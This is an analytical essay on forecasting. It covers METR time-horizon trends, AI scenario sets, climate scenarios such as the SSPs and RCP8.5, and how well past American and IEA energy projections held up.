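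The cost of doing a task with AI is much harder to track. Companies have sold access to large language models only since 2020, so no price series is longer than about six years, and the product has changed throughout. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. A single learning rate cannot summarise a range that wide. The price of AI is also only part of a task's cost, as the turbine is only part of a wind farm's. If a task needs $10 of computing and $10 of a person's time to check the result, and computing gets ten times cheaper each year, the total falls from $20 to $10.10 after two years.

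The most closely watched trend is in the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from 2019 onward. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but every 131 days for models released since 2023. Over three years, the horizon would become 48 times longer at the first rate and 331 times longer at the second.

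Estimates of the recent growth rate also depend on the tasks and the starting date. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates tenfold growth a year since 2024, or a doubling about every 110 days.

A doubling time is an average rate of growth on one set of tasks over one period. It can be right even when the time horizons are wrong, because an error that scales every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At 131 days per doubling,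 that would move the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

METR is also running out of hard tasks, and even the enlarged set was nearly saturated, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results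 useful.

A trend measured on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the exact ratios mean little. Even so, scenario writers should not use METR's chart to predict when AI will do a month of real office work.

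### What could bend the AI trends

One reason growth may slow is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, cannot keep taking a larger share of compute indefinitely. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the fast recent trend partly to a rapid increase in this kind of training, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once it takes up a sizable share of compute. If a developer spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning and raises that amount tenfold each year while its total compute triples each year, the share reaches 37% after three years and would have to pass 100% in the fourth. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. It also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so progress may slow on tasks where success is hard to define.

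AI could steepen the trend by speeding up AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Within days, the group behind AI 2027 responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now all expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

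The estimate is easy to misuse with a doubling time. Doubling the pace would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to 98, and one of 131 days to about 65. But the 131-day trend may already include some of AI's help with research, in which case halving it would count part of the speed-up twice.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had published his own forecasts, scored predictions of AI progress from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress most (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

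| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
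| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most but still far too low. He attributes this partly to progress speeding up in 2024, when he had often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also says he had not fully appreciated that, when progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

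Several features of the exercise exaggerate the pattern. Most of the rows depend on how fast the same few models improved, so together they are little more than one surprise. Forecasts that are too low also fail as soon as a model passes them, while forecasts that are too high cannot fail until their deadline. This hardly affects forecasts for the end of 2026, which had two months left to run, but it matters for forecasts for 2027 and later. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

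### Does AI share a cause with solar power?

Forecasters underestimated both solar power and AI, and in both cases many assumed that fast growth was about to slow. Koomey found that the main scenario in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* held yearly solar installations flat. Each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest data, then held installations flat again. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity in 2018. Installing 100 GW a year for two decades would increase that fivefold and, at Koomey's learning rates, cut costs by 40–50%, yet the projection shows no rise in yearly installations as costs fall. Todd's habit of forecasting midway between two trends was a milder version of the same error.

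Old data also played a part in both. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 projections from 13 IAMs and found that over 85% of the IAMs' solar costs were above the median of their forecasts. Most of the gap disappeared once they corrected the models' starting costs, many of which were higher than solar costs today. The forecasters who expected AI to return to its pre-2024 pace also relied on outdated information, though theirs went out of date in months rather than years.

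Energy modellers built caution into their models as floors on costs and caps on growth, which can only push projections towards higher costs and slower growth. Most AI forecasters' caution came from their own judgement, so they have no model setting to correct.

Raising a forecast does not always make it more accurate. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar has recently, and then levelled off. The exponential curve fitted to solar data up to 2015 gave more than double the true share for 2023, so forecasts for the same technology could be badly wrong in either direction. AI forecasters would do better to state the measured pace and the expected slowdown separately, and to give a cause and a date for the slowdown. If someone predicts that horizons will double every 131 days until reinforcement learning takes up half of training compute, and every 196 days after that, others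 can check which part was wrong.

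## Choosing a set of scenarios and attaching probabilities

A forecast that gives the cause and date of a slowdown still describes only one path. Planners usually want several scenarios, and whoever chooses them decides which futures the planners will prepare for.

### Crossing uncertain factors

Crossing two uncertainties to get four stories is simple, but every other factor then has to fit around those two. An energy planner who crosses fast or slow innovation with strict or weak climate policy has no obvious place for a war that cuts off gas supplies.

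Barani and colleagues added a third axis. Their scenarios for European energy up to 2060 vary in social change, innovation and geopolitical instability. Three factors with two outcomes each give eight combinations, and the team wrote four scenarios. In one, divisions inside the EU and an unstable world hold back its climate targets. In another, conditions are so favourable that Europe might become carbon neutral before 2050. Each extra factor doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors would give 1,024, too many to write up or read.

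Modellers then have to turn the stories into numbers. Barani and colleagues use a table that links parts of each story to model inputs, and note that there is no standard way to do this. If a story describes innovation only as slow, one modeller might assume that the cost of solar panels falls by 3% a year and another might assume 6%. After 25 years, a panel that cost $100 would cost $47 in the first model and $21 in the second.

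### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers reduced this problem by agreeing on some of the numbers as well as the stories. The five stories in the grid that replaced the IPCC's own scenarios are called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The researchers arranged them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard to adapt to a changing climate.

| Storyline | Cutting emissions | Adapting | World population in 2100, original version |
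|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easier | Easier | About 7 billion |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Medium | About 9 billion |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Hard | Hard | About 12.6 billion |
| SSP4, inequality | Easier | Hard | About 9.3 billion |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Hard | Easier | About 7.4 billion |

Each storyline fixes population, education, urbanisation and economic growth for every country. It describes other factors, such as technical progress, trade and diets, in words. It leaves out climate policy and climate damage so that researchers can study their effects separately.

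A modelling team enters the shared figures for population and income, and decides how to represent the descriptions in its own model. It first runs the model without climate policy. It then adds a policy, usually a carbon price, and tightens it until the warming influence in 2100 falls to a chosen level. The label SSP1-2.6 therefore means the first storyline with an extra 2.6 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2100. In the original runs, no team reached 2.6 in the regional rivalry storyline, so that cell of the grid is empty.

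Running one storyline through several models shows how much the results depend on the model, and running all five storylines through one model shows how much they depend on society. But most users see only one "marker" run for each scenario. The seven markers for the newest climate scenarios come from seven different models, according to Carbon Brief. Carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100 total 3,820 billion tonnes in the High scenario and 2,814 billion in the Medium one. Part of that gap comes from weaker climate policy and part may come from the difference between the two models, but users cannot separate the two effects from the markers alone.

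The shared numbers also go out of date. A 2024 update raised SSP2's projected population for 2100 by a billion and cut projected income per person by 10–25% in most storylines. Very different societies can also produce similar emissions, as modellers found when they built versions of the High scenario on both SSP3 and SSP5. They chose SSP3, in which people would find it harder to adapt, because it seemed more useful for studying severe risks.

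### Testing whether a story holds together

A storyline can combine things that would not happen together. Cross-impact balance analysis is a way to check. Experts list the important factors and a few possible states for each, then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, typically from −3 to +3. The total for state *l* of factor *j* is

score(*j*, *l*) = sum over all other factors *i* of the influence of *i*'s current state on *l*

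A scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state.

Suppose a story has weak climate policy, cheap renewables and high coal use. Weak policy scores +1 for high coal use and −1 for low. Cheap renewables score −2 for high coal use and +2 for low. The totals are −1 for high coal use and +1 for low, so the story fails the test. The writer has to change the level of coal use or explain why it stays high despite cheap renewables.

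Researchers later applied the method to the IPCC's scenarios of 2000. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022) reports that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency, while some highly consistent combinations had received little attention. But the test depends on the experts' scores and cannot predict changes in how the factors affect one another.

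Scoring takes a lot of expert time. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had one language model play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations. The researchers then repeatedly altered the scores at random to see which scenarios stayed consistent. They kept over 250,000 words of transcripts, so anyone can look up the reason for a score. But the five simulated experts share the same training data, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

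### The dispute over probabilities

The IPCC published its scenarios in 2000 without probabilities and described them all as equally sound. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that if analysts did not assign probabilities, decision-makers would supply their own, usually with less knowledge of the subject.

Even an analyst who tries to stay neutral ends up assigning probabilities. Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to three emission paths that cause 1, 2 or 3 degrees of warming, and to three views of the climate's sensitivity that add 0, 1 or 2 degrees. Three of the nine combinations give 3 degrees, while only one gives 1 degree and only one gives 5, so the analyst has made 3 degrees three times as likely as either extreme without deciding to.

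Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but society has only one future, which depends on choices people have not yet made. Schneider answered that a probability can also express an expert's degree of belief, which the expert can state openly and revise.

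Both sides had a point, and they disagreed partly about what the probabilities apply to. If a detailed story makes nine independent claims, each 80% likely, the chance that all nine come true is only 13%. Another story could be even less likely, so the probability of a whole story isn't very informative. It makes more sense to ask for the probability of a measurable result, such as emissions above 50 billion tonnes a year in 2100. Experts can estimate that, but their estimate depends on future policy, which it is often meant to inform.

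Climate researchers still do not assign probabilities to their emission scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, say that probabilistic emission projections need judgements that the research community does not widely share. Yet they require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. This ranks the scenarios roughly, but users who need probabilities still have to supply their own.

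### Why counting scenarios gives no probability

The IPCC's collections grew from four scenarios in 1990 to 1,184 by its fifth assessment, according to Guivarch and colleagues. If 60% of the scenarios in such a collection use a lot of nuclear power, readers can easily mistake that share for a 60% chance of heavy nuclear use.

Guivarch and colleagues reject that reading because an ensemble is not a random sample of futures. Some ensembles collect whatever modelling teams submit, so they contain more scenarios from large, active teams, but submitting a scenario repeatedly doesn't make it more likely to happen. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) recount in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* that when the IPCC assessed the 1.5°C target, it left 13 scenarios from one group out of its emission statistics because their emissions were almost identical.

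Missing scenarios matter as much as repeated ones. Only the more optimistic models tend to produce scenarios that meet the strictest climate targets. For example, ten models might put the cost of a 2°C target at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A 1.5°C target would cost twice as much in each, but only the four models with the lowest costs can meet it. Their costs for 1.5°C are 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a median of 5, compared with a median of 5.5 for 2°C across all ten models. The stricter target therefore looks cheaper, even though it costs more in every model that can meet it.

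Modellers can also build an ensemble systematically by varying the inputs of one model. Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues made 33,750 scenarios this way with GCAM in *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios* (2018). This avoids duplicates, but the share of runs with a particular result still depends on which input values the modellers chose. If they test low, medium and high population growth and then add a very high case, the share of runs with high emissions will probably rise, even though high emissions have not become more likely in the real world.

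Guivarch and colleagues propose three steps for using ensembles. The analyst first cleans the ensemble by removing errors and outdated scenarios, and checks for models or assumptions that appear too often or too rarely. Removing scenarios that seem odd is risky, because some may describe the rare disasters that a risk study is meant to find. Next, the analyst either picks a few scenarios by an explicit rule or analyses the full set. Finally, the analyst gives users the data, its documentation and tools for exploring it.

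Scenario discovery is one way to choose scenarios from a large set of model runs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs pass 3°C of warming, and a computer search finds that 170 of these 200 combine cheap coal with high energy demand. If 250 runs in total have that combination, 68% of them pass 3°C. The search shows a planner which two developments to watch, but 68% is not the chance of passing 3°C in the real world. Another way is to group similar scenarios and take one from each group, which keeps the range of results without giving extra weight to repeated ones.

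Beath and colleagues instead keep all the scenarios but weight them by relevance, quality and diversity. If three near-identical scenarios reach net zero in 2050 and two others in 2060 and 2070, the unweighted average is 2056. Counting the first three as one scenario moves it to 2060. Applying the team's weights to the latest IPCC database gave different net-zero dates from those originally reported. The weights correct for how people assembled the collection, but they do not turn it into a probability distribution.

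### How RCP8.5 became business as usual

Schneider's prediction about users came true with RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate researchers picked from published scenarios without making the scenarios' assumptions about society consistent. Its name refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100, and Carbon Brief's recalculation gives 4.9°C of warming by then. It was the only one of the four that assumed no climate policy, so researchers studying floods or harvests often used it to represent a world without one.

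Critics objected to the amount of coal in the high scenarios. Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, says they assume a return to coal as oil and gas run out. This was perhaps somewhat credible when modellers wrote the scenarios, but cheap wind, solar, batteries and shale gas have since made it hard to imagine. Tol cites a calculation by Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi that supplying that much coal might require mining in Antarctica, which an international treaty forbids. He also accuses the IPCC of saying little about the problem while still using the high scenarios prominently.

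In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway by pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of it. This is weak support, because the four pathways had hardly begun to separate by then. A better defence is that a strong warming signal helps physicists distinguish the effect of greenhouse gases from natural variation. Zeke Hausfather, Glen Peters and Piers Forster, quoted in Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, say that the pathway was always meant as a worst case and was never likely. That defends its makers, but it also confirms that many users had misread it.

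The misreading affects how much credit climate action seems to deserve. The old highest scenarios are about 1.7°C warmer than the path under current policies. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* argues that a fairer no-policy comparison is the average of many baseline scenarios, about 3.5°C. By that measure, progress in policy and technology has lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C, or two-fifths of the 1.7°C gap. A politician who claims the full 1.7°C is wrongly treating the highest scenarios as the likely outcome without that progress.

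Van Vuuren and colleagues now call the highest emission levels of the previous scenario round implausible. In the new High scenario, governments roll back climate policies, emissions reach 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, and the central estimate of warming is 3.3°C. Emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, reach 126 billion tonnes in the same year. Some commentators treated the change as an admission of error. RealClimate (2026) replied that researchers replace the scenarios in every round and had planned this change for years. Even so, users treated RCP8.5 as a forecast for years, and the planned replacement does not excuse that.

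Dropping the scenario does not rule out extreme warming, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. In Carbon Brief's analysis, the High scenario has a 5–95% range of 2.6°C to 4.4°C in 2100. Even the Medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. A study of what 4°C would do to harvests is still useful, as long as readers do not take 4°C for the expected result. Most climate models will also now calculate concentrations from emissions, so their results will include the possibility that forests and oceans absorb less carbon.

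### The missing politics

Climate scenarios describe energy use in detail but politics only loosely. Tol points out that in the scenarios the IPCC uses, nobody fights a war and poor countries' incomes catch up with those of rich ones. He blames the need for governments to approve IPCC reports, since a projection of stagnation or civil war would embarrass the government of that country. The scenarios now come from outside the IPCC, but Tol notes that many of the same people are involved in both.

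Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues (2026), in *Climate futures require politics*, find a more technical cause. Researchers who add politics to the SSPs mostly calculate it from existing drivers, such as income. In the story for SSP3, the world of regional rivalry, the rule of law gets worse, but in the published projections it stagnates or improves slightly. Conflict does become more common in projections for SSP3 and SSP4, but by the end of the century it is no more frequent than in recent decades. Scenario users therefore have no real worst case for politics, and the team thinks this probably makes climate action look more feasible than it is. Xexakis, Spatharidou and Bala (2026), in *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, also found that the numbers for democracy diverge from the stories.

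Political scientists cannot forecast coups in 2070, and adding an equation for coups to a model would not help much. But a modeller could assume a collapse in the rule of law in a scenario and calculate its effects on investment and climate policy. This requires no forecast of the collapse, and at least one set of numbers would then match the scenario's story.

### How AI scenario sets compare

Several groups have written sets of AI scenarios, and the most fully documented set comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its team began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important for policy and reasonably independent of one another. Each factor is a yes-or-no question with a definition, such as whether AI can speed up the whole AI research process at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have a binding agreement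 restricting the most powerful models.

Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210, which the team reduced to about ten stories by discussion and expert review. Some of the exclusions say more about the team's priorities than about the future:

- The team left out worlds with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It thought such worlds plausible, but less relevant to policymakers. Anyone who counted the remaining scenarios would conclude that powerful downloadable models always lead to large-scale misuse.
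- It ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI could already automate AI research. But governments could start racing because they expect that ability, well before anyone has it.
- Without an international agreement, it ruled out worlds in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. This is a contradiction if the front-runner is American. If the front-runner is Chinese, it is perfectly possible, and a European government might well want to prepare for it.

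The definitions make the set easier to check than most, but a yes-or-no question can miss important changes. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is a large change, but the answer to the threefold question would probably still be no.

The team also attached numbers to its stories. The compute used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest group of scenarios and 3.5 in the fastest. If those rates lasted five years, the fastest path would end with over five times as much compute as the slowest. The gap would be wider in the scenarios themselves, because the team lowers the rates over time, and by more in the slow scenarios. It describes the numbers as illustrations and says that the comparison between scenarios matters more than any single figure.

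The OECD's four trajectories to 2030 vary mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British government's five futures for 2030 vary in several ways at once, including how capable and safe AI is, who controls it and how widely people use it.

| Set | What varies | Numbers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no factors, covering capability, safety and international politics | Training compute and scores on a test of AI research, by year | Considered, then rejected |
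| OECD | Pace of progress | Ratings on scales of AI capability | None, though it treats all four cases as plausible |
| British government | Capability, safety, ownership, use and international politics | Few, mostly description | None |

Researchers can't easily combine results from these sets. The British set has a scenario in which AI disappoints, the OECD has one in which progress stalls, and the Brussels team has a group of scenarios called the Plateau. They sound alike, but one Plateau scenario includes serious cyberattacks, so weak progress does not mean little harm. If one economist estimated job losses using the British scenario and another used the Plateau, nobody could tell whether their results differed because of the economics or the scenario.

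None of the three sets includes probabilities. The Brussels team wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously instead of concentrating on the likeliest. That is reasonable for a workshop, and some planning methods don't need probabilities. But AI has kept improving quickly since the OECD and Brussels teams wrote their sets, and a stall by 2030 now looks less likely. Without probabilities, a slow-progress scenario keeps the same status until somebody rewrites the set. Climate researchers took years to remove RCP8.5. AI analysts would notice sooner that a scenario had become less likely if each set came with dated probabilities for a few measurable outcomes, such as the size of the largest training run in 2028. AI forecasters already publish such probabilities for test scores and revenue.

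### What a shared set would gain, and what it would fix too early

A shared set of AI storylines would let researchers in different fields study the same imagined world, as the climate grid does. An energy analyst could estimate its electricity use, an economist its wages and a security analyst its risk of cyberattacks. If two economists using the same storyline got different results, they would know the difference came from their models. At present, the IEA's data-centre cases, GATE and the government sets all start from different assumptions.

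The SSPs also show that sharing scenarios can leave researchers working with old data. Researchers finalised the SSP-based emission scenarios in 2015–17, using data that ended in 2015. Climate modellers finished their main runs around 2020, when several of the projected years had already passed, and the replacement scenarios arrived in 2026. AI scenarios go out of date much faster. The Brussels team, which finished in April 2025, warned that even one or two months could change its projections substantially.

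A mistake in shared scenarios also spreads further than a mistake by one team. Other teams may contradict a team that assumes the rule of law never gets worse, but if everybody uses the same numbers, hundreds of studies will agree only because they share that assumption. A small group may also end up making the choices. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke, a long-standing critic of the climate scenarios, counted 29 creators of the new scenario data and found that 16 worked at either IIASA or its counterpart in Potsdam. This does not show that the scenarios are wrong, and few other people may have the skills to make them. In AI, the people with the best data work for the companies whose behaviour the scenarios describe.

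The link between compute and ability would be the riskiest thing to settle early. The grid works for climate because physicists know fairly well how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. Nobody has a comparable rule for how much compute AI needs to run a company or design a weapon. A shared AI set could safely include starting figures for compute and spending, definitions of terms such as automated research, and a few contrasting political situations, including a breakdown in relations between the United States and China. Each team should estimate abilities for itself, and the set should expire after about a year unless somebody updates it.

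## How well past energy projections held up

Researchers have compared about five decades of energy projections with what happened, in studies called retrospectives. Most of these cover either the United States, whose government has published projections almost every year since 1982, or the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*. The errors follow some regular patterns, which analysts can use to estimate how wide the range around a new projection should be.

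### Forecasts for the year 2000

Many American energy forecasts from the 1970s ended in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared them with actual energy use. The United States used 103 exajoules (EJ) of primary energy in 2000, counting fuels before power plants and refineries converted them. A 1979 government review had collected dozens of forecasts for that year, and almost all were higher.

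| Forecast for 2000 | Projected energy use | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 (middle case) | 141 EJ | 37% |
| US Interior Department, 1972 | 201 EJ | 95% |
| US Interior Department, 1975 revision | 172 EJ | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 EJ | 63% |

The 1972 forecast assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, because it had risen in step with the economy for two decades. The Arab oil embargo began in 1973, and prices jumped again in 1979. Households and firms used energy more efficiently, and the economy kept growing on much less energy than the old relationship implied. Even in 1975, after the embargo, the Interior Department lowered its forecast by only 29 EJ, when it needed to lower it by 98 EJ.

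Craig and colleagues conclude that forecasters also underestimated their own uncertainty. Most had learned from the same two decades of steady growth. A planner who took the spread of all the forecasts as the range of possible outcomes would have found the true figure at the very bottom.

Bad inputs were only one cause of error. The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed that in 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both prices were about right, but their projection of energy consumption was more than 60% too high. Other researchers later found that models of this kind give the right consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. They blamed the way the models handled technology. In reality, the high prices of the 1970s pushed engineers to develop more efficient equipment, and people kept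 using it after prices fell.

In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins described a "soft path" that relied on efficiency and renewable energy, and experts judged it largely by their own views on energy policy. In a survey of nearly 200 of them, those who favoured nuclear power and growth gave his analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus. Both groups had a point. Lovins got total energy use in 2000 almost exactly right, but his path showed it falling by then, when it had grown by 1.7% a year through the 1990s. He also had renewables supplying 26% of energy, compared with a real share of 7%. Expert review is therefore a weak test of a scenario when the experts disagree about the subject itself, as GATE's reviewers did.

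Some analysts did better by looking for a limit on demand. By the late 1970s nearly every home in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, so the state's energy commission concluded that growth in electricity demand would slow. It was right, and the electricity Californians used to cool their homes hardly changed between 1975 and 1999. State and federal rules based on the same analysis then reduced demand further, so the forecast was partly self-fulfilling.

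### Totals that hide larger errors

The 1963 forecast by Resources for the Future was about right for 1980, but only by luck. It underestimated growth in the 1960s and overestimated it in the 1970s, and the two errors cancelled out. By 2000 the forecast was no longer accurate, as the table shows.

Errors also cancel within a single year. A country's energy use equals its GDP multiplied by its energy intensity, the energy it uses per dollar of output. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, checked the EIA's main projections from 1982 onwards. Projections of consumption ten to thirteen years ahead were off by only about 4% on average, and were usually too low. But projected GDP was more than 15% too high, and energy intensity more than 15% too low. For example, if GDP is 16% too high and intensity 17% too low, projected consumption is 1.16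 × 0.83 = 0.96 of the true figure, or 4% too low.

Past projections were accurate enough for people who needed only the total, but not for those who needed one of the parts. In 2002 the Bush administration announced a goal of cutting carbon emissions per dollar of output by 18% in ten years. To judge whether the goal required any effort, officials needed to know how far this ratio would fall anyway. The usual ten-year error in projected energy use per dollar of output was nearly as large as the planned cut.

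O'Neill and Desai found no improvement over two decades in projections of energy consumption, GDP or energy intensity. During that time the EIA replaced its model with NEMS, first used for the 1994 edition, which represents many individual technologies. The finding is only a weak test of NEMS, because few of its longer projections had reached their target dates, but it does not support the idea that more technical detail makes projections of total consumption more accurate.

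The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Evaluation, 2005* (2005) reported marked improvement in its projections of prices and net imports. O'Neill and Desai had not studied those projections, but they had criticised an earlier EIA evaluation for averaging each edition's errors over all the years it covered. A ten-year-old edition can be checked against ten years of outcomes and a two-year-old edition against only two, so new editions can look more accurate just because they are new.

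Prices are much harder to project than quantities. In 1980, a group of models projected a 1990 oil price two to three times the actual one, but their projections of oil consumption were off by only about 2%. Consumption changes slowly because people keep their cars and boilers for years, even when the oil price changes.

Projections of totals are more accurate than projections of their parts because errors in the parts can partly cancel. Suppose a total has ten equal parts and the projection of each is typically off by 20%. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 20% / √10, or about 6%. If all ten errors point the same way, the total is off by the full 20%. Projections of totals are therefore most reliable in stable periods, and they lose their advantage when one event, such as a recession, moves all the parts together.

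### Long runs in the same direction

Projections of American energy use have tended to be too high or too low for many years at a time. The forecasts of the 1970s were too high, and the EIA's projections for the 1980s and 1990s were mostly too low. Since the mid-2000s they have been too high again, according to the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026). Total consumption has stayed roughly flat since then, although the population has grown.

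Some of the recent errors come from the EIA's own rules and lean in a predictable direction. The agency's central case assumes that current laws stay as they are and that temporary measures end on schedule. New laws have usually made Americans use less energy, so the agency tends to overestimate energy intensity. Congress has repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar power, so the agency has tended to underestimate both.

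Events outside the model caused the larger errors. The financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic cut demand. From about 2008, drilling companies learned to extract gas and oil from shale far more cheaply than the modellers had assumed. Cheap gas then displaced coal in power stations. In some years, gas production exceeded even the EIA's special case for abundant oil and gas. Nuclear output and electricity prices stayed fairly close to the projections. For electricity prices, this was another case of errors cancelling, because cheap gas and cheaper renewables happened to offset the rising cost of equipment and regulation.

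Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University measured how much harder 2005–2014 was to project. For each of 17 quantities, including the price and production of each fuel, they classed the highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% of the EIA's errors as extreme, treating short, medium and long projections separately. For 15 of the 17 quantities, extreme errors were more common in 2005–2014 than in the ten years before. For ten of them, every extreme overestimate since 1985 fell in those years. Of the EIA's projections for 2012 coal use, 47% were extreme overestimates. The engineers estimated that the probability of ten quantities showing this pattern by chance was below one in 200, even allowing for the tendency of energy quantities to move together.

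An accurate demand projection also does not protect against shocks elsewhere in the system. The California commission's forecasts of peak electricity demand from 1988 onwards were generally within 5%, but the state still suffered blackouts in 2000 and 2001. After a dry winter, its neighbours had less hydroelectric power to export and needed more electricity themselves. Many power plants were also out of service, and loopholes in the new market rules gave suppliers a chance to manipulate prices. Craig and colleagues note that virtually nobody expected this combination.

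### Solar power in the *World Energy Outlook*

Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland compared the 1993 to 2022 editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. Lopez and two colleagues write in *pv magazine* that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections for solar power were far too low.

In the main scenario of the International Energy Agency's 2015 *World Energy Outlook*, the world adds about 144 gigawatts (GW) of renewable power a year until 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015). It had added 130 GW in 2014. In 2024 the world installed 593 GW of solar panels alone, about four times the yearly additions projected for all renewables.

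The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity in 2018. If installations had then stayed at 100 GW a year, roughly the pattern that Koomey criticised, the total would have reached 1,100 GW by the end of 2024. The actual total was above 2,000 GW, according to REN21's *Solar Photovoltaics (PV)*, and the second 1,000 GW took less than two years to install.

Even the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario looks low on solar. Its annual installations peak at 657 GW in 2040, only a little above the 2024 figure, and its total capacity reaches 15,500 GW in 2050. If the world repeated its 2024 installations every year until 2050, it would have about 17,400 GW before subtracting worn-out panels.

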